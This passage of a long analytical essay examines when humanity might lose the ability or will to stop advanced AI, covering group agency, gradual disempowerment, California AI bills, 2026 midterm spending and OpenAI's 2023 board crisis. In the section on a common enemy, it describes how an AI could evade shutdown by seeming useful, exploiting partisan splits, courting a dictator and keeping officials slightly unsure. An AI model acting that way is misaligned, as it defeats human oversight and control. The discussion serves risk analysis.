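The first answer gives a deadline but assumes away the difficulty of acting together, and the second gives no deadline, so neither is much use for planning. Collins adds that ability comes in degrees. East Germans were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their efforts in 1989 would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances. There is no exact level at which a weak ability becomes an inability, and she expects the cut-off to vary with the stakes. Humanity's ability to prevent something might therefore fade over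 decades, as the odds do in the climate calculation.

The sinking boat shows that the missing factor is the time a group needs to agree on a plan. Suppose the swimmers must all be in the water within 20 minutes. If each of them can see what to do, they can wait almost that long and still save everyone. But if they need 12 minutes to meet and agree on who should jump, they have to start by minute 8. After that, Wringe's first variant becomes his second. The boat is still afloat and the swimmers are as strong as before, but it is too late for a meeting, so they can succeed only if enough of them jump without one.

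That may be good enough for a problem where people would act without being prompted. But minute 8 is the real deadline if they would wait for one another, as the soldiers did.

### Forming a body that can decide

If only a group agent can solve a problem and there isn't one, somebody has to create it. This is puzzling because becoming an agent looks like something a group does, and a group that is not an agent cannot do things. Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), answers that the individuals create the group agent. People who found a company, for example, do not need to be a company already.

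Wringe's example is Germany in 1945. One might hold that the German people had a responsibility to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice under the law. No individual German could do this, and no German state was left to do it. But individuals could organise themselves so that there would again be a state with a just legal system, and on his view their collective obligation required this of them.

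He later made this into a general principle. If a group has a stringent obligation that it can meet only through collective action, and that action is unlikely to arise spontaneously, then each member has an obligation to promote, as far as she can, the kind of organisation that would make it possible. An obligation is stringent if failing to meet it would lead to many significant violations of basic rights. The principle is limited to stringent obligations so that minor problems, such as litter, do not create a duty to set up organisations as large as a world state.

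Collins defends a similar duty, which she calls a collectivization duty. Unlike hers, Wringe's principle allows several new bodies where one would not be best, and it derives the individual's duty from an obligation that the whole group already has. They can disagree about whether humanity has obligations and still give a person much the same advice.

Not everyone has to take part in founding a group agent. Albertzart describes an *iterated* ability, an ability to create another ability, such as a violin teacher's ability to turn a beginner into a player. Well-off people in industrial countries cannot act jointly to limit climate change, but smaller groups among them can take steps to turn the whole group into an agent that could. The first deadline therefore applies to those smaller groups.

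Founders can get stuck waiting for one another. If three governments each say "I will join if you will", all three are willing but none has joined. Schwenkenbecher borrows a remedy from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each government also says "I will, if you will if I will". Each has already promised to join if the others do, which meets the condition in the second promise, so all three are committed. In practice, they also have to believe one another, which takes time.

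The invented model from the previous section can show how much this time matters. In that model, all states together had until year 9, provided they could act as one. Suppose they would need four years to negotiate and set up a body that let them do so, and that this body, like a single state, would then need two years to carry out its decision.

| Who acts | Runs out of time | Years to form | Years to act | Last useful start |
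|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Two states | 7 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| All states | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The coalition that can hold out longest is the one people have to start building first. This was true of two states, and it is even more true of all states together. If forming a coalition of all states took seven years or more, it would never have been a useful plan for anyone starting after year 0.

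This is a reason to found the body early, before anyone is sure it will be needed. One of Lawford-Smith's two remedies is to build groups in advance, so that a framework is in place when it is needed. If states had already agreed on the treaty and the voting rules, and needed only six months to set up the body, they could wait until year 6.5. Her other remedy is to make people more responsive to one another, so that they coordinate spontaneously and more problems become like the boat case.

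Founding a body does not guarantee that it will do what its founders wanted. Schwenkenbecher argues that individuals cannot have a duty to make sure it acts well, because once it exists, the group decides and no member controls it. A founder who gives up her last chance to act directly is relying on the body being set up in time and then acting. If there is a 50 per cent chance of the first and then a 60 per cent chance of the second, her plan has only a 30 per cent chance of working. She may do better to help one state that is ready to act now.

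People who miss the founding date may still have something to regret. *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (Wringe, 2025) argues that collective regret can be appropriate even if no individual or group agent was in a position to prevent a harm, provided that people could have formed a suitable group agent. In the model, someone who starts in year 5 is too late to get any of the three plans working, but on Wringe's view, she and the others can still regret that nobody began in year 3. He takes the appropriateness of collective regret in such cases as evidence that groups which are not agents can have obligations. A companion paper, *What Can We Do?* (Wringe, 2025), connects collective capacities with what he calls "co-agential attunement".

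## The claim that political will runs out before technical ability

Gabriel Alfour thinks governments will lose the will to turn off dangerous AI systems while they are still able to. He co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and advises ControlAI, a policy nonprofit, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking.

His 2025 essay *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a hard point of no return, when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. It also describes a soft one, when people could still turn them off in theory, but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". He thinks the soft point will quite likely come first and is roughly as difficult to reverse as the hard one.

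When he announced the essay online, he described the soft point slightly differently, as the moment when we have AI systems we will not *want* to turn off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic relationships depend on them too much.

The two versions can put the soft point at different dates. Suppose ten countries run their armies on AI, and each would turn it off if the other nine did the same. Because they all want to stop, they haven't reached the soft point under the second version. But if none will stop before the others, they may have reached it under the first. These countries need a way to trust one another, whereas countries that were happy with their AI would need a reason to give it up.

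One reader replied that the soft point had clearly passed already. Another brought up GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then restored for paying customers because people liked it. OpenAI was technically able to keep the model off but gave in. However, it was choosing between two of its own products, and bringing one back did not seem to risk a catastrophe, so the episode is weak evidence of what a government would do if there were such a risk.

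Alfour also thinks some chances have already gone. He says it was once conceivable that a single G20 country would prioritize banning artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the systems leading up to it, or that any Western country might decide to fight the big technology companies and lead others in doing so. He now finds this kind of leadership by one country "quite unconceivable". He does not seem to have given up on groups of countries, since he has also posted *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*.

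### Whether will can come back

The commenter who objected that political will can disappear and then return also suggested how one country might still change course. In one scenario, Xi Jinping decides that superintelligence has to be stopped and orders a secret study of how to do it. If the study finds a feasible way, he might demand international negotiations and threaten nuclear war, with China united behind him. Or he might start a secret project to prevent superintelligence without anyone else's agreement.

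In a democracy, AI might wreck the job market while the government does too little to help. Voters could then elect politicians who oppose AI, or scare current ones into opposing it. The commenter mainly doubted that this would happen in time, because four years "is like infinity these days". Stranger scenarios include a military coup whose leaders promise to stop AI.

The commenter admitted that none of this was pleasant or sure to work, since some small group might build a superintelligence despite the bans and threats. So the scenarios show that political will could return, but not that it would return in time.

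Political will can have a point of no return even if it comes and goes. Suppose the hard point is in year 6 and a government needs two years to act, so it has to start by year 4. Its will to act disappears in year 2, and the next election that could restore it is in year 5. Even if voters demand action then, it will be too late to start, so the last useful chance ended in year 2. An election in year 4 could have restored the will in time, and losing it in year 2 would have been only a setback.

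Alfour himself answered differently. He said he meant that everything could become so captive that there is "not really any independent will to govern left", not just that there could be a time when nobody happens to want to regulate AI. If so, the election in year 4 would not help either, because the winners would be as captive as the losers. This answers the objection only if something would keep governments captive through changes of mood and leader.

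### Why a state might stop answering to its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

They argue that people influence these institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and implicitly, because the institutions need their work. A café sells the coffee people want because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour. Workers' share of American national income has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century. They say this implicit influence is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

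The same applies to governments. A state that gets its money mainly from taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labour has little incentive to make sure those citizens are represented.

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year in taxes, 80 billion from workers' wages and purchases and 20 billion from AI companies. A month-long general strike would cost it about 6.7 billion in lost revenue, and turning off the AI for a month would cost at most 1.7 billion. Years later, workers bring in 10 billion a year and AI companies 90 billion. A month's strike now costs 0.8 billion, while a month without AI costs 7.5 billion. Workers still have the right to strike and the government still has the power to regulate AI, but most of the workers' leverage over the government has passed to the AI companies.

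David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argues that democracy spread more because of competition between countries than because of moral progress. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. That advantage disappears if AI does the work and the fighting.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to worsen losses elsewhere. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Decision-makers who resist will lose out to those who don't. People may also not notice that their share of economic power is shrinking, because they could be getting richer from investments or government payments.

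*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, compares this future to states that live on oil money. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on their work. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly prosperous. Their rulers have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government, so they are a better example of people living comfortably without much political power. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. That suggests it matters whether democracy or oil wealth comes first, and the paper does recommend passing the tax before governments lose their reason to do so.

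If this mechanism works, it gives Alfour's argument the support it needs. The government could ignore the public's will even if that will returned in full, because ministers newly elected to office would still need the 90 billion.

It gives less support to his claim about the order of events. States won't stop needing their citizens until AI has replaced a large part of the work citizens do, and AI that can do that work may be close to being able to stop anyone from turning it off. The soft point might then come only shortly before the hard point, or after it. Lobbying could capture a government sooner, but a government that still depends on workers' taxes has a strong reason to listen if enough workers object.

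### Who would be left with power

The online critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose interest in most of their citizens, but argues that some people would keep power. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own shares and land, and AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned income, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. The likely result would be a small, very powerful elite.

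The critic asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose control if AI does what it is told. They are few, deal with one another repeatedly, and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were heading for disaster. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

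On this view, most citizens could pass their point of no return decades before their leaders did. The scenario in which Xi changes his mind would still be possible after the one with angry voters no longer was. But Alfour could reply that the few people still able to turn AI off would be the ones with the most to lose by doing so.

Leaders also have to know that something is wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automated administration can take over a state's real decisions while its rulers keep their titles, because it controls what they hear. In one of its cases, an automated system sent welfare recipients notices of debts that were presumed correct. Poor people found the debts almost impossible to challenge, and for a long time the cabinet did not feel the effects of its own policy. The system delayed a correction but did not prevent one, because the scale of the injustice eventually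 forced a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry.

The critique's other main objection is that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, because by then they will understand the problems better, have powerful AI to help, and have more reason to act as things get worse. This is reasonable for people who still have leverage, but everyone else becomes less able to act as their reasons for acting grow. In the invented budget, for example, a strike costs the government least at the point when workers have the most to complain about.

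*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for a long time. The critic doubts this because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would be either good enough to solve it or bad enough to cause a more familiar disaster. Two participants in another online discussion had a similar disagreement. One expected imperfect AI to take a little more control every year, which people would tolerate because the benefits were so large. The other expected a one-time, partial loss. If humanity lost 2 per cent of its remaining control every year, it would have less than half left after 35 years, whereas a single 10 per cent loss would leave it with 90 per cent and might never lead to a point of no return.

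The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies more simply that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will probably keep these powers, at least formally, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether a government that no longer needs its voters would keep obeying them.

Another objection is that the process might break down before it finishes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Building AI takes money, electricity and functioning supply chains. If unrest or an economic crash cut these off, it might also end the companies' hold on the government, though a crash can't be relied on to come at the right moment.

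### Whether people would see a common enemy

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, gives another reason to expect too little resistance. Ruthenis argues that people living through an AI takeover would never see it as a war between all of humanity and an obviously hostile machine, which is how people often imagine it. Even while the AI system was gathering power, it would be useful to many people and have a respectable explanation for everything it did. Anyone who called for drastic action would risk looking hysterical, so governments would stick to slow, measured responses.

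The system could also exploit existing divisions. If its existence became a party issue, Ruthenis says, it would immediately have about half of American politicians on its side. If that failed, it could offer its services to a dictator in exchange for protection. The point of no return would come when its efforts to gain influence began to beat the efforts to stop it, even slightly.

Ruthenis thinks the difference between being 90 per cent and 99 per cent sure matters a great deal when people have to act together. Suppose ten officials must all sign an order to turn a system off, and the chance that each signs is equal to their confidence that it is dangerous. If they decide independently and are all 90 per cent sure, the chance that all ten sign is 35 per cent. If they are all 99 per cent sure, it is 90 per cent. An AI system could therefore survive by keeping the officials slightly unsure,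 without persuading any of them that it was safe.

One reader asked why a system this capable would bother to hide, since concealment takes time and effort, and poisoning the water or building an army of drones would be quicker. This is hardly reassuring, because an open attack would alert people too late for them to respond. Another reader expected humans to have many AI systems of their own, with origins too varied for all of them to turn against humans together. Someone else replied that the most powerful systems will probably be copies or variants of a single model, so they could all be misaligned at once.

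A better reply is that a state can act without shared alarm. In the invented example, if one official can give the order alone, 90 per cent confidence gives a 90 per cent chance of action. The US government acted without humanity uniting first in June 2026, when it banned Claude Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the commentator Liron Shapira called the reasoning behind the ban boneheaded but welcomed the ban as proof that "we can actually pause AI". But banning one company's model is much easier than stopping every company, and a government that acts for bad reasons may also reverse its decision for bad reasons.

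### Missing will and unused will

Alfour has suggested that people who argue about AI risk should say whether they mean that there is little slack, that we are unwilling to use it, or that we are unable to use it. The same distinction helps with political will. A country may do nothing about AI because few people care, or because many people care but their concern never becomes policy.

An opinion poll can show whether people are worried, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a government will act. Suppose 70 voters in 100 tell a pollster they want AI development slowed, but only four would change their vote over it. A party with a safe majority can ignore those four, but one that expects to lose 52 to 48 can win if three of them switch to it. The same opinions can therefore have a large effect or none. If the government were captive in Alfour's sense, the number of voters who switched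 would make no difference, because no party that could win would act.

American politics did not look that captive in early 2026. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece hostile to Trump, describes how he removed barriers to AI development in January 2025. When Congress would not pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, he tried to impose the ban by executive order that December. By March 2026, with discontent growing ahead of the midterm elections, he was accepting some regulation on the issues that worried the public most. But regulating the most unpopular uses of AI is a much smaller step than deciding to stop building more powerful systems.

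It may still be technically possible to stop. An article in Persuasion argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process that is hard to hide. The political will needed for a ban depends on what it forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI. In the invented budget, a government that signed it could keep collecting most of its 90 billion. It might therefore be willing to forbid more powerful systems long after it became unwilling to turn off its existing ones.

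## The AI safety community as larger actors enter AI policy

A ban of any kind needs politicians who care about AI risk, but some of the people who first worried about that risk preferred to keep politicians out of it. In a comment on his 2020 post, Kokotajlo wrote that starting a political movement could easily do more harm than good. He thought that once an issue becomes politicized, people stop weighing risks against benefits, and two extreme camps fight, with one occasionally winning. He preferred to keep AI risk out of the mainstream for as long as possible and to work through think tanks, policy research and lobbying.

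The reader, who was Dutch, was more hopeful about politics. The reader thought that if AI risk became a party issue in the United States, at worst one of the two parties would take it seriously. That party would win about half the time, which was better than having no chance of real government action. The reader also thought that if nobody found a technical way to make AI safe, the only option left was to delay it. AI companies and academics would both oppose a delay, and because companies could always outspend their critics on lobbying, only a popular movement would be strong enough to beat them.

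Kokotajlo preferred staying quiet, but he accepted that a movement becomes necessary when there is massive organized opposition. In 2020 he didn't see any. By 2024 technology companies were fighting a safety bill in California, and in August 2025 some of the industry's richest backers launched a campaign fund of about $100 million, so by his own test the argument for staying quiet no longer applied.

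### Share and amount

When larger actors take an interest in an issue, the people who were there first will usually have a smaller share of the influence, though they may not have less influence in absolute terms. Suppose that in 2020 a few researchers could raise the chance of some safety law by one percentage point, and nobody else was trying to affect it. By 2026 they can raise it by three points, but companies can lower it by ten. The researchers' share of the influence has fallen from 100 to 23 per cent, even though the amount they have has tripled.

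People in the AI safety community may well feel weaker, because a law they support is now less likely to pass than when nobody else was paying attention. But a point of no return depends on how much difference an actor can make, so a falling share of influence doesn't show that the community has reached one. Following one kind of law through several attempts to pass it helps show whether the community can make less difference than before.

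### Four California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the first of these bills. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, so the community was directly involved in it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a similar disaster.

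OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model might be just as dangerous.

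Wiener tried again with a narrower bill, SB 53. As *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes, he appealed directly to the big AI companies, worked with Newsom's office and built the bill around a report the governor had commissioned from AI experts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, helped lead work on the report. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the new bill. Anthropic endorsed it late in the session and was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

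Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who expose dangers. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from companies that don't comply, and a state department must recommend updates to the law every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, this time with the backing of both OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary" and "flexible". An earlier version of the bill would also have given developers who passed an assessment a defence against some lawsuits, but McNerney's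 office does not list this among the signed law's provisions. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Required | Required | No change |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No change |
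| Outside audit | Required every year | Not required | Voluntary |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No |

Two years after the veto, California had three laws on the safety of advanced AI, up from none. Outside audits had also returned, with the support of two of the biggest labs, but neither of the provisions that could have stopped a company from releasing or running a model had. Several labs were already publishing safety plans when SB 53 passed, so for them the law mostly made a voluntary practice mandatory. That has some value, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary practice, but it is much less than the community asked for in 2024.

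### Paris and the safety institutes

Between the veto and SB 53, national governments began to describe their work on AI differently. Britain hosted the first global AI summit in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave much more of the programme to investment, jobs and public services. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.

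A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include resisting foreign regulations that would burden American companies.

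Britain mostly dropped subjects that people worried about catastrophe had not prioritized, and its institute kept testing the most powerful models. The American institute, by contrast, took on the job of defending the industry it had been set up to examine. A year earlier it had hired Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, to lead its safety work. Such appointments bring the community's knowledge into government, but the next administration decides how to use it.

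### The community's money and its opponents'

For most of its history, the AI safety community spent its money on research and policy work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (April 2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits over the past decade, and described a shift towards reaching the public directly. One video that the British nonprofit ControlAI paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million views, compared with just over 8,000 for all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026.

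The industry's campaign fund, Leading the Future, was a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife were also among the biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

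A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the two networks after the congressional elections of November 2026:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
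| Candidates who won seats | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The $63 million is Public First's own figure. Official filings up to 6 November show less on both sides. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million from groups that want tighter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. The $44.4 million also includes spending by what Gage calls AI Populists, whose main complaints are about data centers and the power of technology companies. On either count, the side that wanted tighter rules spent more.

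It is unclear how much of this money belongs to the safety community. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it is spent on elections. Ynet's *Defeat for the AI giants* (2026), which retells a Politico investigation, puts Anthropic's gifts to groups linked to Public First at about $40 million. The condition may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and advertising on policy, other donors can put their own money into elections.

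The community's share of spending also depends on which donors one counts. Public First accounts for 54 per cent of what the two AI networks spent, but about 9 per cent if one adds the $166 million spent by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the more than $445 million that Elon Musk put into the elections. The 54 per cent figure is a better guide to a fight over a particular bill, because neither Fairshake nor Musk was mainly trying to influence AI law. The 9 per cent figure is closer to what a member of Congress sees when working out which donors could end her career.

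### What the money bought

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act. He ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. By Sledge's figures, the networks spent more than two-fifths of their primary money on him. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one, but Bores lost. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network had spent $8 million to defeat Bores and the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation.

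The victory also lost Leading the Future a donor. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a promised second gift of $25 million after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. (Lab employees also published their views in a letter in July.) Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, later said he would not give again.

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins in 48 races is weak evidence of what its money achieved, even though it looks much better than Public First's. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why with the figures for Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner 92 per cent of the time. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A super PAC can raise its success rate as high as it likes by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future spent about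 $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Two groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican in a South Carolina Senate race that had become close, and she lost.

Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, to the US House of Representatives. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reports that Public First's nonprofit arm put another $3 million into supporting him in October. Public First also backed Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law and won a closely contested House seat there.

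The wider results were good for anyone running against the technology industry. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in exit polls, 56 per cent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional elections, because more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats took both houses and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. With a swing that large, many critics of the industry would have won whatever they had said about AI.

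The ballot measures are also weaker evidence than they look. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and permits. People could have voted for them over local concerns such as noise, without having any view on superintelligence.

### The case that larger actors outbid the community

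Contests between two Democrats are a better test of what money can do, because a national swing between parties can't decide them. California held several in 2026. Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on races for the state legislature, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat more left-wing ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). At least nine of the candidates they and other businesses supported won.

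Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had her party's endorsement and a solid lead over her closest Democratic rival in her own campaign's polls. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Her outside supporters spent $500,000, and she did not advance past the primary. In another district, outside groups spent $9 million on the moderate candidate and $450,000 on her opponent, and the moderate won.

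These legislators would have to pass any successor to SB 53. On the outbidding view, a small group can influence an issue only while influence is cheap, and the price rises once somebody stands to lose billions. The community could match its opponents in a few congressional races in 2026, but only with help from people who had themselves grown rich from AI.

Opponents of regulation also need fewer votes than its supporters. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, so 41 can block one. Supporters also need a majority in the House and a president who won't veto the bill. NDTV Profit adds that a determined opponent can often get a bill watered down without defeating it. That is roughly what happened between SB 1047 and SB 53.

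Some of the money may influence AI policy without changing any election results. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, argues in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that the spending was meant to intimidate lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. If she is right, the most important effect of the $8 million spent against Bores is that lawmakers will not introduce some bills, which would not show up in a count of wins and losses.

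The public is also a larger actor with its own priorities. Ynet attributes the safety side's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and data centers. Kokotajlo had feared something similar in 2020, when he wrote that being on the winning side was only worth it if people like him could decide what that side demanded. Angry voters could get strict zoning rules and higher taxes on data centers while nobody did anything about misaligned AI.

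The companies can adapt to a change of government, too. Miller and Morris write in *The United States turns on the barons of Silicon Valley* that before the election, Meta and the data company Palantir hired lobbying firms with closer ties to the Democrats. OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the party's Senate leader.

### The case that the community works through them

The other reading is that the community no longer needs to outspend large actors because those actors have absorbed its ideas and people. In 2024 OpenAI fought a bill that included compulsory audits, and two years later it supported a framework for voluntary audits. The man who wrote the bill is now going to Congress. OpenAI employees helped stop the company's president from giving the campaign against regulation another $25 million, more than the safety side spent on Bores.

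Politicians with no obvious debt to the community have started to use its arguments. In his victory speech, the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff accused technology executives of building bunkers while they warned that their own product could cause human extinction. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants her party to make a ban on superintelligence a priority from its first day in charge. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, describes safety groups celebrating because their allies were about to run congressional committees.

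Campaign spending has also been an unreliable way to buy a politician's views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails. In California, Larsen's group spent millions against a candidate who wanted a moratorium on "anything related to AI", and her rival was trailing when the Los Angeles Times reported the results. One political scientist told the paper that early, uncoordinated spending had made the candidate it opposed better known.

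If this reading is right, the community still has plenty of indirect leverage, but only through allies who have their own goals. A lab may support voluntary audits because it has come to believe in them or because they make compulsory ones less likely. Anthropic may support rules that it thinks will make AI safer and that its competitors will find harder to meet than it does. As long as the interests of the lab and the community coincide, an outsider can't tell which of them is leading.

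The community also disagrees about what to ask for. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between people who want to persuade AI developers to stop advancing and people who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. A lab can hire and fund the second group and adopt its proposals without giving up its main business, so that group's growing influence inside the labs would be poor evidence that the first group has any.

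### Evidence that would tell the two apart

Both readings predict more laws like SB 53. They differ on what happens when a safety measure would make the large actors give up something they want to keep. If California made its voluntary audits compulsory over the objections of OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be hard to believe that the larger actors had outbid the community. If disclosure rules kept passing while every proposal for a compulsory audit or a power to block a release failed in committee, the community's ideas would seem to have influence only because the labs permit it.

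Public First will face a similar test the first time the AI safety community wants a law that Anthropic opposes. If the network campaigns for the law and Anthropic keeps donating, the network is more independent than its funding makes it look. If it stayed silent, it would be acting more like part of the company.

Researchers could also compare how two groups of legislators vote. The first group narrowly won with support from technology money, and the second was attacked by it but narrowly beat candidates it supported. The supported candidates ran in similar circumstances whether they won or lost, so if the first group votes against AI regulation much more often than the second, the money probably changed the law. There were few such races in 2026, so a small difference would mean little, and the comparison would miss Haworth's bills that nobody dares to introduce.

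Within the labs, the sign to look for is a decision that safety staff changed against the company's commercial interest. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. If a lab then commissions an assessment under it and delays a profitable model because the result is bad, the community will have something close to what it asked for in SB 1047. But the law as it stands would also let the lab release the model the day after the bad result.

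## OpenAI's board in November 2023

An outside assessor can only warn a lab about a dangerous model, but OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 but could not make the decision last. He had his job back five days later, although no court had overruled the directors.

### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company to raise the billions of dollars it expected to need for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) said that the nonprofit's board would control the company, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for developing AGI safely. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their financial stakes. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything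 above that. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 but had no seat on the board, so the company's largest investor had no formal say in who ran it.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. These three held no equity in OpenAI. Sutskever's vote gave them the majority they needed.

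### The five days

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement, published by OpenAI (2023), gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. Brockman quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others did too, including the director of research. Microsoft said it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023).

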